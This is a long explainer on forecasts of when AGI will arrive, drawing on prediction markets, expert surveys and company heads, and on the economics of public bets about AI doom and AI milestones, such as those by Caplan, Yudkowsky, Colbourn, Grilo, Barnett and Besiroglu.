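- It averages 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and gets at least 75% in each of them.
- It solves 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.

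Both questions also require the system to be "unified", so the same program that plays the game must be able to describe what it sees and explain its answers. The exact wording matters because some people have bet money on how these questions resolve.

Language models passed the exam-style parts some time ago, or came close. The other parts are awkward for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A company that trains on most of the public internet can't easily show that its model saw fewer than ten SAT papers. No company earns anything by mastering the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* under these rules, and somebody would have to organise the conversation test. One trader bet against the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" rule. An AI could in principle take over most office work while both questions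 stayed open.

### Why the Metaculus dates moved later

According to Forethought, the average forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. At another point the median was 18 October 2025. Both dates have passed, and since 2025 the median has mostly moved later.

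| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | May 2027 | October 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Differences of a few months mean little, because the date for the first general system moved back fifteen months between August and October 2025, then forward four months by November. An undated copy of Metaculus' question list shows 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The second is earlier than any date in the table for the first general system.

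The larger movements are easier to interpret. Between August and November 2025, the date for weakly general AI moved seven months later in about three months, so the most heavily weighted forecasters had become more doubtful. From November to July 2026, it moved nine months later in eight months. A median recedes at about that rate when the annual chance stays constant and nothing arrives, as in the earlier example. Over the same eight months, the date for the first general system moved eight months earlier.

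FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks the dates given by well-known forecasters, found a similar pattern. Most of those who changed their minds during 2025 moved their dates later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. If opinion about AI in general was growing more confident in 2026, the weakly general date probably failed to come closer partly because of its odd criteria. But a few hundred new visitors can replace nearly all the weight behind a median, so the change could also come from a change of forecasters, and the published medians can't show whether it did.

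### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey, in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute chooses who takes part. Every month it questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

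The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper counts a system as AGI only if customers can buy it and it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that outdid nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but lost to good film editors would not qualify.

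Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

These experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80% chance that it happens this century multiplied by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057 rather than 2050. These figures are approximate, since the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

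The panel expects large effects sooner than that. The institute uses a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together these make 35%, well above the median of 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because a few high answers raise an average more than a median, but some panellists apparently expect AI to have effects that large without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

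In an earlier wave, the institute asked what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best description of 2030, then wrongly reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would pick "rapid progress" should have answered 30% even if she thought rapid progress impossible. The physicist titotal, who criticised the first *AI 2027* model, published an analysis of the mistake, and the institute revised its report. The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will say later, but it avoids the problem because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

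The panel's dates may be too late, because forecasters of this kind have repeatedly underestimated AI's results on tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

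The institute drew the same lesson from other benchmarks in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, suggesting that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, because benchmarks consist mostly of the easily checked tasks at which AI does best. A forecaster who was wrong about olympiad problems may still be right about film editing. Superforecasters seem to have learned more from their errors than the experts have. They now expect AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability in 2028, while the experts expect it in 2030.

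### How wording moves a date by 56 years

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much larger group, the people who publish AI research. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before METR published its time-horizon measure. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied.

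AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of 2042 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median was 2061, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Researchers gave much later dates when asked when machines would be able to do every occupation.

| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation |
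|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

These answers conflict. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the extra time firms need to put AI to use, but AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, which shouldn't depend on how quickly firms adopt AI.

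AI Impacts says the cause is unclear. The questionnaire asks about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before it asks about all jobs, and this order may bring to mind the ones that are hardest to automate. The wording affects the forecasts more than eight years of AI progress, which moved the date for every task by only 19 years.

Forecasts for AGI are much earlier under a looser definition. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

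The forecasts also depend on which researchers are surveyed. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that company researchers and academics disagreed about explosive growth. Including more company staff in the sample would probably have made the forecast dates earlier. Company staff see more of the newest systems, and they also work among people who expect those systems to succeed.

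### Dario Amodei's 2026–2027

Company heads have given much earlier dates than any of these groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the vast majority of their forecasts, panelists expected far less progress than the company heads who warn of imminent superintelligence.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, according to Forethought, he said that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would come "possibly" by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second forecast is less confident about 2026-2027 and firm only about the 2030 limit, so if no such AI has arrived by the end of 2027, only the first will look wrong.

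A year later he had loosened that forecast too. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* said that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% sure it would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. That hunch implies 2027 to 2029, a year or two later than his original window. His long-range forecast changed more. If "almost certainly" meant 95%, he had earlier given a 5% chance that powerful AI would not arrive by the end of 2030, and he now gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive by early 2036.

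Moving a date by a year or two after a year has passed is roughly what a constant annual chance would produce, so the change is not scandalous. His original window runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a miss. But people who made plans around "2026 or 2027" were relying on wording he dropped after a month.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has also pushed back his forecast. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been steadier, and in January 2026 he gave about even odds by the end of the decade.

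Others give no dates, which makes their claims hard to disprove. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calling superintelligence "in sight", and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that its Astra model might begin the age of AGI.

Company heads know things that outsiders don't. METR's November report relied on unreleased models, and Amodei had seen their results long before METR did. Company heads also raise enormous sums from investors who have to believe in the product, but this doesn't show that they are insincere, since someone who expected AGI in 2060 would be unlikely to found such a company. They can also influence the date. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slower development and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to it,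 so any date they give now depends partly on what they decide to do.

### Ege Erdil's 2045

Wording explains only part of the disagreement. Amodei's description of AI that beats almost everyone at almost everything is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but the dates are still decades apart. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives the best defence of the later dates. In 2025, his median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

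In his essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and in conversation with Patel, Erdil starts from what AI has gained through more computing power. Over roughly a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI gained a handful of major abilities, such as playing difficult games, writing fluently and reasoning through mathematics. To do a remote worker's job, it would need several more: keeping a project going for months, learning from colleagues, coping with unfamiliar software and noticing when an instruction makes no sense. If those abilities require about as much additional compute as the earlier ones did, the three or four factors of ten that companies can still afford before growth slows will produce some of them but not all.

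He also thinks that AI's successes make the rest of the job look easier than it is. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimates Vinge used, observed that it is easy to make machines play chess and do algebra but hard to give them the skills of a small child. One explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do algebra has had almost no time to evolve. People notice when machines do algebra because they find it difficult themselves.

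Recursive self-improvement could overturn this argument by getting much more out of each unit of compute. Erdil doubts that it will, because researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need chips. A million brilliant AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the same machines. Past improvements in method also came while compute was growing fast, and nobody has seen how quickly they would come without that growth.

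The evidence since then counts partly against Erdil. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on what AI researchers can add. However, METR measured well-specified tasks, while Erdil's argument is about the rest of the job. His milestone is also one of the hardest to reach, because full automation includes the tasks that are most difficult to automate. AI could do 95% of remote work in 2032 without proving him wrong.

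Until recently, even a forecast of 2045 would have seemed early. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "short timelines" meant expecting human-level AI in ten to twenty years. Many people who now defend long timelines expect it in the same span.

### Ord's case for planning on many dates

Toby Ord thinks most people shouldn't try to choose between Amodei and Erdil. In his essay for Forethought, he points out that the forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a curve for when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging them would be reasonable. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

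Ord believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that it will more likely take ten or twenty. He suspects that much of the disagreement between people who make one claim and people who make the other comes from their describing different parts of the same probability distribution.

To help with planning, Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into American presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that one would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared. Ord also warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the experts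 also think it may stay quiet, and she can't wait for certainty, which may come only with the eruption.

He thinks governments should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the chance that it arrives later. If it arrives in 2035, there will be a different US president and perhaps different leading companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Plans tied closely to the politics of 2026 would be of little use by then, but slow work such as training students or founding a research field would have had time to produce results.

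Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He doesn't put that share higher partly because early work on AI safety has an advantage, as fewer people are doing it now than will be later.

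Ord's case for humility is weaker when some forecasters have better evidence than others. An outsider has no strong reason to give the median academic's forecast from December 2024 as much weight as the forecast of someone who has seen METR's results from November 2026. Ord gave his own range before those results were reported, and it should probably be earlier now, but his way of comparing plans doesn't depend on his dates.

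Suppose a person uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 numbers and assumes that her work will be worthless once AI matches top experts. A project that produces its results in January 2029 keeps 72% of its expected value and one that produces them in January 2033 keeps 37%, so the slower project is worth choosing if it would do about twice as much good. Now suppose she reads the November report and concludes that such AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the first date and an 80% chance by the second. The projects then keep 40% and 20%, and the slower one still has to do twice as much good. The choice between them depends only on how likely AI is to arrive by the second date if it hasn't arrived by the first, and that chance is about one half under both forecasts.

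## Bets on the end of the world

People can publish forecasts at little risk to themselves, so sceptics often ask those with short timelines to bet on them. But someone who bets on ordinary terms that AI will kill everyone can only lose, however sure she is. If she is wrong, she loses her stake, and if she is right, neither she nor anyone who could pay her will be alive.

In an end-of-the-world bet, the person who expects survival pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world is still here on an agreed date. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects a premium and pays out only if things turn out fine. He thought that $1 should buy a promise of about $2 in twelve years if the pessimist put up collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. The two offers would be equally good for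 a lender who expected half of the pessimists without collateral to default.

### Caplan's $100 and Yudkowsky's $200

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Caplan, who is proud of never having lost a public bet, paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for US inflation, if unaligned AI (AI that is not under human control) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Greenwich time.

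Most of the detailed terms define what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that obeys them. If everything looks normal, Caplan and Yudkowsky will treat the world as intact and ignore the possibility that an AI is deceiving them. Caplan's heirs can collect his winnings, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

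The bet is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. In a comment on Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. So, half-seriously, he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to make use of that winning streak. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date, although he added that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

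### What an observer can infer from the terms

Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, since 1.055¹³ is almost 2.01. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If they did, he could not double his money as fast elsewhere.

For the borrower, the calculation also depends on how she values money at different times. Suppose she cares only about the average result in dollars, and let *p* be her probability of doom before the deadline and *r* the yearly rate at which she discounts future money. If *r* is 2%, she regards $102 next year, after inflation, as worth $100 today. She receives $100 now and repays $200 only if the world survives, so she gains if

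100 > 200 × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)¹³.

With no discounting, she gains only if *p* is above 50%. At a 2% discount rate, the expected repayment is worth about $155 × (1 − *p*) today, so she gains if *p* is above about 35%. At 5.5%, the $200 is worth about $100 to her today even if she is certain to repay it, so any nonzero chance of doom makes the bet worthwhile.

The same formula works for the shorter bets that Greg Colbourn made later, with an exponent of about 3.7 instead of 13.

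| Borrower's yearly discount rate | Lowest chance of doom at which she gains, 13-year bet | Lowest chance of doom at which she gains, 3.7-year bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | Any chance above zero | 39% |
| 10% | She gains even with no chance of doom | 29% |

Suppose a borrower accepts the 13-year bet only for the money, and an observer knows that she discounts at 2%. The observer can conclude that she puts the probability of doom above 35%, but can't tell whether she puts it at 36% or 99%. Without knowing her discount rate, the observer can't conclude even that, because two people who both think doom is impossible could still want to make this bet if one was paying 10% on a credit card and the other was earning 2% on savings.

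Someone who expects AI to make people very rich has another reason to accept, because she would repay in dollars that mattered little to her, as in the earlier example of the woman whose income rises tenfold. Suppose she doesn't discount, and gives a 15% chance to doom, 40% to wealth that makes a dollar worth a tenth as much to her, and 45% to little change. Repaying $200 then costs her the equivalent of $98 on average, so she gains slightly from the bet even though she puts the chance of doom far below 50%.

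The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. Financially, there isn't much difference. A 13-year loan of $100 at 6% a year costs $213 to repay. If inflation averages 2%, Yudkowsky's inflation-adjusted $200 will come to about $259. A pessimist who can get that loan should prefer it to the bet, because she gets the same $100 now, repays nothing if the world ends, and repays less if it doesn't. Sumner thought the bet made sense only as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record.

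Yudkowsky had already heard this objection to a market he proposed in 2007. People who expected a later apocalypse would pay an ounce of gold a year to people who expected an earlier one, who would pay back two ounces a year once their date had passed. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the market would only reproduce interest rates, which mix people's beliefs about the future with their preference for having money sooner. In a 2012 forum discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, Yudkowsky called the objection close to decisive and wrote that he should simply have said "Oops".

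Another of Yudkowsky's bets isolates the AI question better. A reader of Caplan's blog reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. No bank offers those terms. Without discounting, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of both things happening is below 1%. But even this bet doesn't show how likely he thinks doom is, because someone could put the chance that low if they were sure either that the AI would kill everyone or that nobody would build it.

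### Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan

For nine years, Caplan found nobody else who would accept his terms. In the meantime, Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, made a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo. Grilo was a donor who had become sceptical of spending on AI risk and preferred to help farm animals. Colbourn had written that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

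In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) set out the terms of the bet. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI rather than to Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. The money will go to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. If he can't choose, it will go to the last one he named, which was The Humane League, a farm animal advocacy group, when he published the terms.

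Doubling money that quickly requires a real return of about 21% a year. Grilo estimated that his investments would grow about 20% in total over the same period, so he would gain from the bet even if he received only 60% of what Colbourn owed. He expected to receive about 90%, which would add roughly $8,700 to his donations.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay. At those odds, the table shows that the bet is roughly neutral for him if he doesn't discount future money and profitable if he does. However, his main reasons for accepting it were that he believed €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would at the end of 2027, and that he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger.

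In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman called it a bad bet for Colbourn even given Colbourn's own beliefs, because he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral if the lending platform failed. Even at 15%, he would have repaid about €16,700, so the bet was still the more expensive way to raise the money unless he thought the platform was quite likely to fail. Several other people immediately offered to bet against him, one of them for a six-figure sum, which suggests he could have bargained for better terms.

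On 21 April 2026, Caplan announced on his blog, *Bet On It*, that Colbourn had accepted a version of the Yudkowsky bet as well. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan has paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The post mentions no collateral and no plan for the money.

Caplan pointed out that he would now double his money in under four years instead of almost thirteen. He also said that people worried about AI should think he is more likely to lose than in 2017, because AI had advanced faster than most people expected. Both points are right, but a borrower has to be much more confident about timing to take the new bet. To break even on either bet, a borrower who doesn't discount has to believe the chance of doom is 50%. That works out to about 5% a year if the risk is spread evenly over 13 years, and about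 17% a year over 3.7 years.

Both of Colbourn's bets were still open in December 2026, with no reports of an early settlement or a change in terms. The first repayment is due just over a year later.

### Whether the pessimist will repay

A person who is certain the world will end in 2029 has no reason to own anything in 2030. She will spend the money, and if she is wrong, she may have nothing left to repay it with. One participant in *Betting on bad futures* concluded that believing in imminent doom is itself evidence that a person is a bad credit risk. If AI looks more alarming in 2029 than it did in 2026, the pessimist will also have more reason to spend whatever she had saved for the repayment, shortly before it is due.

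Collateral would protect the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. A pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. One of Grilo's readers told Colbourn that he would do better to give his own money directly to PauseAI. A house works better as security, because the pessimist can keep living in it while the lender holds a claim on it. She can also repay from what she earns after the deadline, although she may declare bankruptcy instead.

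Colbourn had the assets for a bigger bet and said he would go up to $250,000, selling a rental property if necessary, but he couldn't find a reliable way to guarantee the repayment. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract secured on his house. Both sides would have to trust an escrow agent, and an automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have to hold far more than the debt in case prices crashed. In March 2025 a post on the same forum offered a legal template for a conditional gift as an alternative to wagers on AI doom.

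Grilo's only security is an informal signature and Colbourn's reputation. When a commenter suggested that a true pessimist would spend everything and deal with the embarrassment later, Colbourn objected that this willingness to ruin things for everyone for short-term gain was what had made AI dangerous. Grilo found it reassuring that Colbourn's motive was to help others. Because Grilo thinks extinction is very unlikely, nearly all the risk in his bet is that Colbourn won't pay. His bet therefore depends mostly on Colbourn's character and isn't much of a position on AI.

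### Whether refusing shows insincerity

Caplan ended his 2026 post by taunting AI pessimists. He wrote that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thought they obviously would do if they took their view seriously.

Whether that is true depends on how likely they think doom is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 would expect to repay an average of $450 of Caplan's $500, so she should refuse unless she urgently needs $250. She shouldn't borrow much elsewhere either, because a 10% chance of never having to repay is worth about as much to her as an annual interest rate 3 percentage points lower, and few people would take out an enormous loan because a bank had cut its rate by that much. Most people would still consider a 10% chance of extinction an emergency.

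The taunt is stronger against someone who puts the chance at 50% or more, because the saving is worth about 17 points a year to her. She should at least be slow to pay off cheap debts. Daniel Kokotajlo says he does this. His family has kept its student loans, and he financed a car over the longest available term when he could have paid cash. He has also made prepaid bets worth about $1,000 in total. He said they were not rational and that he made them only to prove he was serious.

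Even a confident pessimist has reasons not to go further. She may be wrong, and would then face years of debt and need the savings she had spent. If she has children or wants to prevent the catastrophe, a few years of expensive holidays may not appeal to her much. Many people feared nuclear war during the Cold War without emptying their bank accounts, and few people now doubt that their fear was sincere.

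The bets that people do accept can also be misleading about the bettors' beliefs. One reader of Caplan's first post mocked the idea that staking a sum that hardly matters over 13 years could prove someone's sincerity about the most serious question of the day. Colbourn's €10,000 is harder to dismiss, but it brought publicity to a cause he supports. A commenter on Grilo's post worried that losing money on bets to gain publicity makes it harder to learn what people really believe. Colbourn was open about this motive, and said he would rather have bet against an enthusiast for faster AI than a fellow effective altruist, because that would have made a stronger statement.

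### Tyler Cowen's challenge and Rohit Krishnan's answer

The economist Tyler Cowen wants pessimists to bet in financial markets instead, where an exchange handles payment. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) tells them to buy puts. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value if the market crashes. He doesn't count owning shares that have gained from AI, because such shares can earn a normal return even if their owner is completely wrong about the future. He thinks people's bets against the market show what they really believe. If pessimists object that markets are bad at pricing rare, distant risks, he replies that puts must then be cheap, which is more reason to buy them.

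The weakness of this advice is that a put pays only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. Suppose a put costs $3 and pays $50 if share prices halve within a year, and a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone that year. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a panic would halve share prices beforehand, the put is worth $5 to her and she should buy it. If she thinks that chance is only 5%, the put is worth 50 cents. Her belief about extinction is the same either way, so her refusal to buy the put doesn't show that she is insincere. She may expect extinction to come without much warning, or after a boom in AI shares.

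Rohit Krishnan responded to the usual excuses in an essay on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. Some pessimists told him they had already acted on their beliefs by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He answered, like Cowen, that this was a bet on AI becoming important, not deadly. Others said that markets would never react to the danger in time. Krishnan pointed out that these pessimists must believe both that they are right and that they will never convince anyone else. Investors make the most money by holding an unpopular view that others later adopt. If pessimists can persuade the public, prices should move well before the end, and they could profit by repeatedly buying long-dated puts or by betting on a crash in particular industries.

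This is a real difficulty for people who campaign for a pause and expect to succeed. A pause would probably hurt the shares of AI companies, and campaigners who had bet against those shares would be alive to spend their winnings. They could still lose everything while they waited, as Krishnan concedes. Puts expire, so somebody who is right about the crash but two years early has to keep buying new ones.

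He also imagined asking a bank to build something more suitable, such as a "Perennial AI Doom Swap" with no end date. The buyer would pay premiums until an agreed disaster occurred, then receive a large sum. He thought a bank would sell such a thing to anybody with a few million dollars, but that it would be complicated and expensive. It would also need a disaster bad enough to trigger the payment but not so bad that it destroyed the bank.

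Krishnan at first suspected that Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz were wrong to say that such beliefs can't be traded. He came to agree with them about the belief that AI will kill everyone so suddenly that the day before will seem like any other, because no market bet on it would pay. He complained that this belief is also impossible to disprove, and thought that the people who hold it could only try to persuade others.

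Pessimists can also bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on new data centres. Suppose a woman can stake $10 to win $90 if a moratorium passes, and agrees with the market that the chance is 10%. The bet is fair in dollars. But if she expects an 80% chance of surviving to use the money with a moratorium and 40% without one, she values the possible win at $7.20 and the possible loss at $3.60, so she should take it. This assumes she would otherwise have saved the $10, since money she could have spent before the end is worth more to her. If many pessimists bet this way, they will push up the market's price and lead other people to overestimate the chance of a moratorium.

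## Bets on what AI will be able to do by a set date

Nobody can collect on a bet after the end of the world, so people who disagree about AI often bet on a milestone that should come well before then, such as a computer winning a medal in a mathematics contest. Both sides can expect to be alive and still want the money when the bet ends. However, it is hard to find a milestone that has much to do with what they disagree about.

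### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, a writer on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from becoming extremely dangerous. Matthew Barnett, who has written Metaculus questions about AI, and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They would bet at even odds that at most one of seven milestones would happen by 1 January 2026, or at 3:1 in their favour that at most one would happen by 1 January 2030.

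| Milestone | What Barnett later thought of it |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A company trains one model with over 10³⁰ operations, or with over $1 billion of computing | The trend was fast enough to reach this before 2026 |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
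| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on an estimate that probably exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot does the dishes with an ordinary dishwasher, at close to human speed and with under 1% errors | Still a sound prediction |
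| Tesla's self-driving makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

A bettor who risks *a* dollars to win *b* breaks even on average if the chance of winning is *a* / (*a* + *b*). At 1:1 odds, each side must think its chance of winning is above 50%. At 3:1, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a better than 25% chance, while Helm-Burger had to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would happen. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He took it because he could win three times as much as he could lose.

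Someone who agreed with the original post could still reasonably refuse the bet. Suppose someone gives dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and is certain that it would bring at least two of the milestones. To be 75% sure of winning, they must also believe there is a 64% chance of two milestones happening if dangerous AI does not arrive. Barnett thought that anyone with short timelines should believe this, because the milestones were so much easier than AGI. Some readers disagreed about the physical milestones, and one pointed out that an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

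### Why Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early

A few months after the offer, Google's Minerva model solved more than half of the MATH problems. The previous best score had been 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had described it as difficult. Barnett then downloaded the problems and looked at them closely for the first time. Many were routine, and the calculating website Wolfram Alpha could solve some of them. The 6.9% score had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even points.

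Barnett took this to mean that the test was easy, and moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. A reader who wanted to bet against him replied that it was also evidence about AI, since existing models had apparently been better at mathematics than anyone had noticed. Both can be true, but Barnett later reviewed the milestones and found a similar mistake in almost every one. He concluded that the bet had been bad even for someone with fairly long timelines.

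He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, and both paid. One winner reserved the right to return the money if the world turned out better than he expected. At the time, it was doubtful whether AI had met even one milestone. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required over 80% in each of the 57 subjects.

The olympiad gold, in July 2025, is the only milestone with an undisputed date. Barnett and Besiroglu had borrowed its criteria from Paul Christiano, who had his own bet on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives their estimates of the chance as 8% and 16%. Three years after the offer, a forum commenter thought AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, leaving only the robot and the Tesla. By that count, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet anyway.

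Play-money traders were less sure. In February 2025, more than a year after both men had conceded, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still showed an 8% chance that they would win the 2026 version. Barnett had explained that they could still win if people stopped publishing results on the old benchmarks. AI would then have the abilities, but the document that the terms required would not exist.

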